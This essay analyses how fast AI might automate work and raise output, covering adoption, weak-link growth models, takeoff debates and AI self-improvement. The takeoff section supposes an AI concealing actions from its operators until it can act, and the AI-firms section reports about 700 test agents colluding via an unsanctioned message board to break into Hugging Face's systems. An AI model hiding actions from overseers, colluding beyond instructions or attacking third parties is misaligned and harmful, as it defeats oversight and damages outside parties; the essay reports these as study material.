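In the same talk, Narayanan said he considers the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the 2025 essay, the two had already conceded that they might be wrong about this, but in the talk Narayanan made the exception part of the thesis. He still denies that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception matters because the history of electricity is evidence about technologies that did not improve themselves,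 so it can't show whether AI will improve itself.

Narayanan's slides also raise a problem for using the performed share to track AGI. He predicts that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, as the internet already does, and notes that the internet had only small effects on productivity. If every lawyer used AI for a minute on each contract, the performed share for contract review would reach 100%, even though people still did almost all of the work. A high share is therefore evidence of AGI only if most of the AI use it counts is automation.

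### Whether AI could spread faster

One reply is that generative AI has already spread faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of US adults had used it within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that this comparison ignores how little people used generative AI and how much more a computer cost. The objection about usage is a good one, since AI accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. The difference in cost explains why generative AI spread faster, but doesn't disprove that it did. Anyone forecasting adoption should expect a technology that people can try for free to spread faster than one that requires an expensive machine.

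*Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might differ more fundamentally, by adapting itself to the job. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but a capable AI agent might read a company's files, connect to its software and write the new procedures. If an agent cut the $20,000 set-up cost in the earlier example to $2,000, the break-even point would fall from 364 contracts to 37, and many more firms would have a reason to switch.

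But integration also requires things that skill can't supply. The agent can't give itself access to confidential files or decide who is liable when it misses a clause, and much of what it needs to know isn't written down. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore strongest for regulated work and work that depends on unwritten knowledge. It is weakest for work such as programming, where an agent can read most of what it needs and test the result.

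New firms could also avoid the problem by building around AI from the start. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that nimble start-ups, or companies that disregard rules as Uber disregarded taxi laws, could take business from cautious competitors. Customers would then switch to AI even if no existing firm reorganised. The new firms would still have to win customers' trust, and in fields such as law and medicine they would need licensed professionals.

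The Census figures show no sign of this yet. Larger firms use AI more, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees report using it. Over the winter and spring, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but not significantly among smaller ones. This is weak evidence against the reply, because most small firms are not new, and a few fast-growing start-ups would barely change the average. Figures by firm age would be a better test.

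### From a worker's output to a firm's results

AI can save workers a lot of time on a task without making their firm produce much more, because the gains shrink at each step from task to output. Suppose AI halves the time a lawyer spends on contract review, which takes up 40% of her job, and 30% of lawyers use it this way. Lawyers as a group then save 6% of their time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3). A firm profits only if it uses the saved time for something else or pays for fewer hours. If the reviewed contracts wait two weeks for a manager's signature, the firm's customers won't notice any difference.

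Estimates of the gain also depend on the method. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate from conversations with Claude that implies a nearly fivefold rise in productivity on the tasks concerned, but they assume starting gains of 35% to 57%, based on field trials and leading firms. Trials include work that a conversation may not show, such as fixing the result later.

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas suggests why even the gains found in trials don't appear in national statistics. Trials usually study narrow, well-defined tasks, and participants often get training. Ordinary workers choose for themselves when to use AI and may use it badly or for unproductive tasks. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, only 36% of workers felt they had received proper training in AI.

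The small share of work that AI performs may be a sufficient explanation. If AI makes the tasks it performs 26% to 36% cheaper, as Korinek and colleagues' assumptions imply, and performs 1.4% of all work, it saves about 0.4% to 0.5% of the economy's labour costs. That saving built up over several years, while US productivity rose by about 2% a year, so it would be hard to detect even if every trial's results were correct.

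Results for firms and industries are more encouraging, though less certain. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly performed better commercially. AI may not have caused the difference, since successful firms have more money to spend on new technology. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, as reported by TechInformed, found positive but uneven effects on labour productivity. The paper forecast stronger effects in 2026, especially in finance and highly skilled services.

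One pattern in the Census data fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account particularly well. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to have reduced employment. Once Bonney and colleagues accounted for those two factors, the number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link with job cuts. Giving workers chatbots seems to have little effect until the firm changes how it operates.

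Their critics can point to Bick and colleagues, who found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people whose jobs include a task commonly done with AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. This is plausibly because learning to use AI takes effort once, after which each further use is easy. The share of cognitive work that AI performs could then rise quickly among workers who already use it, even before the remaining firms adopt it. Employment might respond much later, when firms reorganise.

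## What a rising share does to output

If machines came to do half of an economy's tasks, output might stay the same, double or rise much further. The result depends on how tightly the tasks are linked to one another and on what the displaced workers do next.

Suppose a workshop has ten workers, five who cut wood and five who assemble it, and makes 100 chairs a week. Then a machine starts cutting unlimited wood for free. If the cutters leave, the workshop still makes 100 chairs a week, because the assemblers can't work any faster. If the cutters learn to assemble, it makes 200. Assembly is a weak link, an unautomated task that limits total output because the other tasks depend on it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the example of the iPhone, which needs design, manufacturing, marketing, retail and customer service. Failure at any one of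 these can destroy much of the value of the rest.

Most tasks are more flexible than this. With free wood, the assemblers might order parts cut more precisely and spend less time fitting them. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use about 5% more of it relative to the other, so its share of spending falls. If σ is zero, firms need tasks in fixed proportions, as in the workshop. If σ is one or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

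### Why the last few tasks matter most

Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. The standard formula for total output, Y, is then

1/Y = the average of 1/Yᵢ over all tasks

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. At first, people do everything and spread their time evenly, so every Yᵢ is 1 and Y is 1. AI then takes over a share s of the tasks and does unlimited amounts of them for free, so 1/Yᵢ is zero for those tasks. The workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour. For those tasks, which make up a fraction 1 − s of the total, 1/Yᵢ is therefore 1 − s. The average is

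1/Y = (1 − s) × (1 − s), so Y = 1/(1 − s)²

Automation raises output by removing weak links and by freeing workers to move to the remaining tasks, and each raises it by the same factor. For example, automating 50% of tasks doubles output if the displaced workers stay idle and quadruples it if they move.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives a general version for any elasticity σ below one, with an exponent of 1/(1 − σ) instead of 2. The table shows its implications, including growth in a year when the automated share rises by five percentage points.

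| Elasticity | Output at 10% automated | At 50% | At 90% | Growth from 0% to 5% | From 50% to 55% | From 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | 5% | 11% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 27 | 8% | 16% | 169% |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 4 | 100 | 11% | 23% | 300% |
| 0.8 | 1.69 | 32 | 100,000 | 29% | 69% | 3,100% |

A steady rise in the share can therefore look sudden in output. With an elasticity of 0.5, a five-point rise adds 11% to output in the first year, but raising the share from 90% to 95% multiplies output by four. Those five points are half of the tasks that people still did, so twice as much labour is available for each remaining task. A lower elasticity weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

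These numbers assume that AI works for free, which matters most when nearly all tasks are automated. Output rises suddenly at that stage only if AI is almost free, not just cheaper than a person. Suppose each automated task still takes a tenth of the human effort it used to, for checking and upkeep. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90% of tasks then raises output 6.8-fold instead of 100-fold, and going from 90% to 95% raises it by only another 20%.

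The share in the formula also covers all tasks, including physical ones. Suppose cognitive tasks make up 62.4% of the total, the figure Korinek and colleagues use for cognitive occupations, and people keep all the physical work. Automating every cognitive task would then multiply output by about seven. If the automated share of cognitive tasks rose by five points a year, growth would be 6.5% in the first year and 17% in the last, after which this source of growth would run out. Such growth would be extraordinary by historical standards, but much less sudden than in the table.

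Workers may also be slow to move to other tasks. A displaced lawyer can't quickly become an electrician, but the formula assumes that people are equally good at every task. If nobody moves, the exponent is only σ/(1 − σ). Jones and Tonetti use this version to estimate the effect of unlimited, free cognitive work, which they take to be half of all paid labour and so a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth. Unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with 0.3.

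### Why automation hasn't made growth explode

Machines have been taking over tasks for more than a century, while US income per person has grown at about 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation contributed to productivity growth, using data on US private business from 1950 to 2023 and on five separate industries. Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

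Putting those shares into the formula with an elasticity of 0.3 gives a sixfold rise in output, or about 2.5% a year. Labour productivity in the data grew at a similar rate, 2.3% a year. The share rose by only about two-thirds of a percentage point a year, so output did not jump even when the share passed 80%.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. This estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgements of how fast tasks were automated. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum drops to 0.1 points.

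The elasticity of 0.3 between tasks was chosen for two reasons. First, estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and these should exceed the elasticity between tasks because they include the effect of automating more tasks. Second, computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if the elasticity is below one. The evidence is not precise enough to establish 0.3, and other values up to 0.5 seem plausible.

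Their model also explains why a task can pass the break-even point without any jump in output. When a machine gets cheaper continuously, firms switch to it as soon as it costs the same as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gains come later, as the machine keeps getting cheaper. But if a new AI model can suddenly do a task at a hundredth of the human cost, much of the gain is available at once.

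Jones and Tonetti then project growth, allowing automation to speed up the research that leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. They had put the gain at 19% in their January draft, and they warn that the numbers may change again. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite in the model around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

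In the slower projection, output is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always have to do 3% of them, so output would be a poor guide to whether full automation was coming. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones expects AI to affect growth only modestly in the medium term, though he accepts that its abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

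In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that research in the model improves all tasks in general, whereas firms have strong incentives to direct it at the weak links. He also suggests treating AI as a digital worker whose numbers can grow with investment, so that human labour would no longer be the scarce input. Both changes would probably speed up growth, but Coey doesn't model by how much.

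Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the model but disputes the timing. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI and robots will outdo people at whichever tasks growth requires by about 2030, and that growth will be at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented in a talk. The post argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. But if energy becomes the weak link, as Bayesian Investor expects, growth will still depend on how easily the economy can do without more of it. The prediction about robots also assumes that AI's progress at cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, and the post gives little evidence for this.

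### When computing can do every task

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens if eventually no tasks remain that only people can do. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing, including physical work by controlling machines, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work, which Restrepo's July draft called "accessory", can stay fixed while the economy keeps growing. It might include hospitality, crafts and, he suggests, academic economics.

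In the model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its value would rise until it was worth spending computing on. People may keep some supplementary work, because the same computing is worth more elsewhere. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

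Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of computing, H is the computing it would take to replicate everything people do, and A is the output from each unit of computing. Labour and computing now simply add up, so a shortage of one no longer holds back the other.

Output then grows as fast as computing does. A worker's wage equals the value of the computing needed to do the same work. If $20 of computing can do an hour of a lawyer's work, she can't earn more than $20 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows.

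Computers could take years to match the work of the whole human population. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. If replicating a person's work took as much computing as a brain does, those computers could do the work of 1,000 to 100,000 people. If their computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, they could do the work of eight billion people in roughly nine to thirteen years. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and AI may need much more or less computing than a brain does for the same work.

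Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could always set up a separate economy without it. Some workers could lose even if the total rises. He acknowledges that the argument fails if people need land or energy that the AI economy has made expensive.

Growth does not explode in Restrepo's model, even when AI does the research, because he takes the growth of computing as given. It does explode in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, because richer economies invest in more and better machines.

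In Restrepo's model, the transition can be smooth or jagged. If computing is scarce, firms automate each task only when they can spare the computing, and wages change continuously. If computing is plentiful but AI lacks some abilities, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and the wages of people who depend on that task may drop suddenly. Late 2026 has features of both cases, since chips are scarce and AI still fails most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

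### If physical work costs far more to automate

Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but have been hard for machines, while the reverse is true of much mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this pattern to Restrepo's model by making physical tasks much more expensive to automate than cognitive ones.

In Bara's example, replicating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replicating an hour of cognitive work, and the supply of computing grows by 22% a year. AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Between those dates, workers receive about half of all income.

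The dates depend heavily on the growth rate. If computing grew 3.3-fold a year instead, AI would take over cognitive work in about two years and physical work in about fifteen. The factor of ten million is also a rough guess, and robots need motors and batteries as well as computing.

Restrepo already allows some tasks to need far more computing than others, so a high computing requirement only delays his conclusion. Labour keeps a share of income permanently only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate or the supply of computing stops growing. Bara's example also uses an elasticity of one, which keeps labour's share at half for decades. With a lower elasticity, physical work would limit output and its share of income would rise, so people might earn a growing share of the economy's income while doing a shrinking share of its tasks.

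### What standard models imply about full AGI

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay from April 2026, the economist Tom Cunningham argues that standard economic models give extreme results when they include AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can, including physical tasks through a robot. He starts with 100 million human-equivalent AIs, one for each high-end chip likely to exist in 2030, and doubles their number every year.

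Cunningham uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is one, and gives labour a weight of two-thirds. He says that doubling the labour force each year then raises output by a third a year. The function gives 59% (2^(2/3) = 1.59), so he understates his case. As the extra output pays for more capital, growth approaches a doubling every year, until land, energy or minerals run short. When growth gets that fast depends heavily on his assumption that one chip can replace one person, which he doesn't defend.

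Cunningham argues that slow adoption wouldn't prevent such growth. If potential output doubles every year, it will be 32 times its starting level after five years. Even if the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, actual output will nearly triple in that time, with growth rising from 3.5% in the first year to 56% in the fifth. But to keep closing the same fraction of a gap that doubles, firms would have to adopt roughly twice as much new technology each year as the year before, and evidence from slower-growing technologies can't show that they could.

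Several economists Cunningham names expect much less growth. Tyler Cowen argues that intelligence has limited economic value, since IQ is only loosely related to pay. Cunningham answers that his calculation increases the number of workers, not their intelligence. John Horton points to technology's mostly good record and doubts that economists have much insight into very large changes. Others think people will always pay extra for services from humans. Cunningham thinks this could preserve some of labour's income but wouldn't stop the output of everything else from growing.

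He also considers the argument that weak links will restrain growth. If AI can do everything people can, he says, human labour can't be a weak link, so an economy still held back by human labour hasn't reached AGI. He reads Jones and Tonetti as predicting modest effects because they expect AGI to be decades away.

This is true by his definition, but it leaves open how long an economy might spend just short of AGI and how much might change in that time. An economy where people still did 5% of tasks wouldn't have AGI in Cunningham's sense, but with an elasticity of 0.5 and free AI, its output would already be 400 times what it was before automation. If the automated tasks still took a tenth of the human effort they used to, output would be about eight times its level before automation.

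## Whether the share would rise smoothly or in a jump

People who study AI have argued since at least 2008 about how long the world would spend just short of AGI. The economist Robin Hanson argued then for a gradual transition, although he expected the first AIs to be human brains copied onto computers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later became the main defender of the gradual view, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

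### Christiano against Yudkowsky

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI. That system would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast as AGI would bring. He called this a slow takeoff. The name can mislead, because on this view AI has large effects sooner than in a fast takeoff, where little happens until the decisive system appears.

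Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double. In a fast takeoff, annual growth might go from 3% to 3,000% without a period of growth near 30% in between.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, disputed the essay's inference from technology to impact in 2021, arguing that a system with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the impact. DeepMind's first AlphaFold could predict protein structures, he noted, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. He also suggested that no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

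Some thresholds lie outside the AI. A faster way to design vaccines makes little difference if approval takes most of the time. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide all of them, and might then act. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, in which case the four-year doubling would never happen.

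The two also disagreed about what human evolution suggests about AI. Humans can build nuclear power plants and chimpanzees can't, even though their brains are much alike. Yudkowsky concluded from this that a small change in design can open up a wide range of abilities at once. Christiano thought the comparison was weak because evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so AI's usefulness should improve more steadily. Yudkowsky objected that this explains why AI might differ from evolution but gives no evidence that it will.

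Christiano has the better starting point for the share of cognitive tasks, because employers buy mediocre products if they are cheap enough. A slightly worse contract reviewer, for example, would find customers. Yudkowsky's examples mostly come from settings where second best is worth very little. But each task has a minimum standard that employers will accept, and Christiano's argument doesn't rule out machines reaching that standard on many tasks at once.

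Neither kind of doubling has happened yet, so the test doesn't yet support either side. It is also a poor test of how the share rises. A task that switches to machines at its break-even point adds almost nothing to output at first, so the share could jump before growth did. A rise can also be smooth without being slow. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but the slope is steep, and mentions a model in which AI goes from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them in about three years.

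### The spread of break-even points

A steady fall in AI's cost can produce either a smooth rise or a jump. Suppose the all-in cost of using AI falls fourfold a year for every cognitive task (the numbers are invented). AI is about to become cheaper than a person at the easiest task, but costs 10,000 times too much at the hardest. The other tasks lie evenly between these two, in the sense that each fourfold fall in cost brings in the same number of them. AI then becomes cheaper at every task after

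log(10,000) / log(4) = 6.6 years

and the cost-effective share rises by about 15 percentage points a year. If AI costs only 3.2 times too much at the hardest task, the whole process takes ten months. The table shows how long it takes for other ranges, and for a faster fall in cost.

| How much too expensive AI is at the hardest task | Costs fall fourfold a year | Costs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
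| 3.2 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| 100 times | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 times | 6.6 years | 4 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 10 years | 6 years |

Forecasters who agree about prices can therefore disagree completely about the share. Tasks may also bunch together. If half of them lay within a fourfold band in the middle of the 10,000-fold range, the share would rise by 50 percentage points in one year and by about nine points a year before and after that.

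The best evidence on the spread is still Svanberg and colleagues' range of break-even prices for computer vision, from less than $1,000 to more than $100 million. If costs fell fourfold a year, they would take over eight years to cross that range. But part of the range reflects the size of firms, and a general-purpose model that needs almost no set-up would bring large and small firms' break-even points closer together. Progress that makes AI easier to adopt could therefore also make the share rise more steeply.

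The example assumes that AI can do every task at some price. If many tasks instead require the same ability that AI lacks, one new model could add them all to the share at once.

### Waves and tides in AI's abilities

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI's abilities jump in this way at ordinary work. The paper describes a crashing wave, in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and a rising tide, in which it gets somewhat better at almost everything.

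The researchers, from MIT's FutureTech group, used GPT-4 to pick out the O\*NET tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They collected one or two written examples of each of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then rated how a manager would view the results, giving more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant the manager could use the result without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

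Models scored at least 7 in 60% of cases, at least 8 in 49.7%, and 9 in 27%. The rate of usable results ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for the parts of installation and repair work that involve text.

The length of the task made surprisingly little difference. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the ratings is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T

where p is the chance of a usable result and T is the number of minutes the task takes a person. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data on software and research tasks, the slope was −1.08 instead of −0.27. The last column below applies METR's slope to a model that does equally well on one-hour tasks.

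| Task length | Success with the slope from workers' ratings | Success with the slope from METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

METR's slope fits the wave picture better, because success falls off sharply beyond a certain task length and each new model moves that limit outward. Mertens and colleagues looked for a flaw that might explain why their own slope is flatter. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope. Errors in the estimated task lengths would flatten their own curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. They think the difference more likely comes from the kind of work, since METR's problems usually have a definite right answer and much office work doesn't.

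Newer models did better on short and long tasks alike. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across task lengths, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. But larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

If the trend continues, the best models will produce usable results for these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, and work of at least average quality 85% to 96% of the time. Near-perfect success at average quality might take until 2035. An earlier version of the study projected usable results 80% to 95% of the time by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (April 2026). Mertens and colleagues regard their projections as an upper bound because the growth of computing may slow.

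Even if success rates rise smoothly, automation could come in a jump. An employer who needs usable results nine times out of ten has no reason to switch to a model when its success rate rises from 60% to 80%. In these data, the length of task that models could do at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Getting from six-minute tasks to five-day tasks takes about ten doublings, so at that pace nearly all the tasks would pass the employer's threshold within a little over two years of each other. At METR's pace of one doubling every 131 days, the ten doublings would take more than three years.

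The flat curve is therefore weaker evidence for gradual automation than it looks. It means that AI improves slowly at any one task, but also that it becomes good enough at tasks of different lengths at similar times. Other differences between tasks, and differences in how reliable each employer needs AI to be, would spread out the times at which employers switch from people to AI.

A smooth average can also hide jumps in single tasks. If a 60% success rate means that AI always succeeds at 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest, workers could see AI suddenly master their task even while the share for the whole economy rose steadily.

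The survey's tasks were also easier than real work. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and no task required it to open a file or ask a colleague. Models had to answer in at most 700 words, which may have limited them on longer tasks. The data end in the third quarter of 2025, just before scores on the Remote Labor Index began to climb steeply. That climb looks more like a wave, even allowing for the index's low starting point and all-or-nothing scoring.

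### AI that improves AI

Any trend in AI's abilities could stop holding if AI began to do most of the research that improves AI. Each generation might then arrive sooner than the last. Tadepalli asks under what conditions this feedback would keep accelerating progress even if a laboratory got no more chips and hired no more researchers.

In Tadepalli's model, AI has to improve in two respects. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency is how much research it does with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, a laboratory has more AI researchers, but they have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more tasks. Progress also gets harder over time, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

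The model expresses this as two rates of return:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here β measures how much harder progress becomes as AI advances, and λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, allowing for duplicated effort. Advances in AI technology raise efficiency at a rate η and shrink the share of tasks left to people at a rate μ. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between research tasks. Efficiency returns of one mean that doubling all the research done so far doubles the amount of research the same chips can do. The feedback sustains itself only if both returns are above one.

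Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from their likely ranges. Most of the uncertainty is about efficiency, where estimates of the rate of progress differ tenfold. The feedback sustained itself in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

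Even self-sustaining feedback could start slowly. In the long run of the model, doubling the total amount of research multiplies the growth rate of AI technology by 2^(r − 1), where r is the lower of the two returns. The growth rate therefore rises by only 5% if r is 1.07, but doubles if r is 2. These increases compound, and in both cases the model eventually predicts infinite progress in a finite time, but if r is 1.07, growth would look like that of an ordinary good decade for much of that time.

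The model leaves out the computing power that laboratories need to train new models and run experiments, and a shortage of it could slow or stop the feedback. On the other hand, it holds the number of chips fixed, although the real number is growing quickly. Tadepalli describes a broader 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which AI is one sector in a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy, so progress elsewhere also helps AI.

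AI companies report that AI already speeds up their research, but their reports do not settle the question. Each company publishes different statistics, and Tadepalli finds it unclear whether these are the ones that matter. Research could also be faster today even if returns are below one, in which case the acceleration would fade.

If the feedback did take off and AI's costs fell a thousandfold a year instead of fourfold, AI would cross the 10,000-fold range in the earlier example in 16 months. But this would require the costs of checking, set-up and failures to fall as quickly as the cost of computing. Some critics also doubt that a data centre full of AI researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would learn how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. Such knowledge comes partly from experiments and experience, which take time however clever the researcher is.

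### A general remote worker

Another argument for a jump is that AI may replace whole jobs instead of single tasks. If an AI could join video calls, read the company's files, remember what the team decided last month and learn new duties from a colleague, a company could give it a departing lawyer's account. The company would not need to redesign its procedures, because the AI would follow the existing ones. Set-up costs would almost disappear, and all the cognitive tasks in a job would pass to the AI at the same time.

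Arithmetic gives this argument some support. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and the company can do without a person only if AI gets all ten right. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that success at one task doesn't affect the others.

| AI's success rate at each task | Chance that it gets all ten right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Across the table, AI's success rate at each task rises by less than half, but its success rate at the job rises about 30-fold. Gradual improvement at tasks can therefore produce a sudden improvement at jobs.

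But employers don't have to wait for AI to master all ten tasks. If it does six well and cheaply, the company can hand those over and give the lawyer other work. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to change in this way instead of disappearing. If Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions applies to office work, a large part of the work may already have moved by the time the general remote worker arrives. The last step would then be a jump when measured in jobs, but a smaller one when measured in tasks.

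Narayanan's case against drop-in replacements, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, relies on a comparison with the electrification of factories. The comparison is weaker for drop-in replacements than for other kinds of AI. Factories had to change because their layout suited steam power, but offices already suit people, and a general remote worker would by definition work as people do.

It would still face the access and liability problems that hold up other AI agents, and slow steps elsewhere in the company, such as getting a manager's signature, could cancel out the time it saved. The share of work that AI performs could therefore jump well before output does.

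How many jobs an AI worker could take at once depends on what has been holding AI back. If AI lacks the same few abilities for most cognitive jobs, such as remembering context for months, one model that had them could make all those jobs feasible. If each job requires something different, such as perfect accuracy in accounting, trust in sales and authority in management, the jobs will not all become feasible with one model. In the MIT study, AI's success rates varied fairly little across job families, which is some support for the first possibility. But the study left out the parts of a job most likely to differ, such as dealing with other people.

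### Firms that run on AI

AI might also change which firms survive. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish an AI's competence (its skill at tasks such as programming) from its coordination (how well it works with others). They argue that AI can become very competent without transforming the economy, because people work in organisations and AI has to compete with those organisations.

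Their example has 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are good at helping others work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, because the weak skill lowers the result. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would be more competent than any of these people alone but less competent than the team. This may be one reason high scores on tests of single models have had so little effect on employment.

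Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their members have to spend more time keeping one another informed. In the example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the firm's average coordination. Coders and writers have a c of 0.75, which gives a best size of six. At 0.90 it is about 17, at 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above one, there is no best size, and a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. A single AI firm could then take over any market large enough to absorb its output. Steady progress in coordination would do little to the size of firms for a long time and then do a great deal.

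AI does not seem to have reached that point. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information or checked results badly. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. Copies of one model do have advantages over people, such as being able to share all their information about a task without summarising it.

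Imas and colleagues also mention an incident from July 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents in a security test were supposed to work separately but set up a message board. Some 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown, since the agents were not doing what their developers had asked. But hundreds of agents coordinated rather well to carry out the attack, so the incident could equally suggest that AI is closer to the threshold than the tests imply.

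### Why wages might move first

In the model, the number of people with each skill is fixed, but anyone can copy an AI for the price of computing. Before AI arrives, each coder or writer earns 4.15 and each coordinator earns 2.41, measured against a cost of 1 to run one copy of the AI. Much of this pay reflects scarcity, because buyers want more output than 14 people can produce.

Once AI matches the average person in both competence and coordination, AI firms expand output until its price in the main market falls to the cost of producing it with AI. Everyone still has a job, but coders and writers now earn 2.90 and coordinators 1.30. If AI then becomes better than everyone at coding and writing but no better at coordination, coders and writers move to a smaller market and earn 0.39. Coordinators earn slightly more, 0.48, because they make teams of AI more productive.

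By then, coders and writers have lost 91% of their pay, but they keep working as long as any firm will pay them more than 0.25, which is what not working is worth to them. This is the reasoning behind Imas's prediction that AI will probably affect wages before employment or market structure.

The prediction depends on pay being able to fall. Minimum wages, contracts and employers' reluctance to cut pay would push firms to reduce hiring instead, so employment might fall first in countries or occupations where wages are rigid. The model has a similar result when Imas and colleagues raise the value of not working from 0.25 to 1. Nobody will then work for less than it costs to run one copy of the AI, and people lose jobs.

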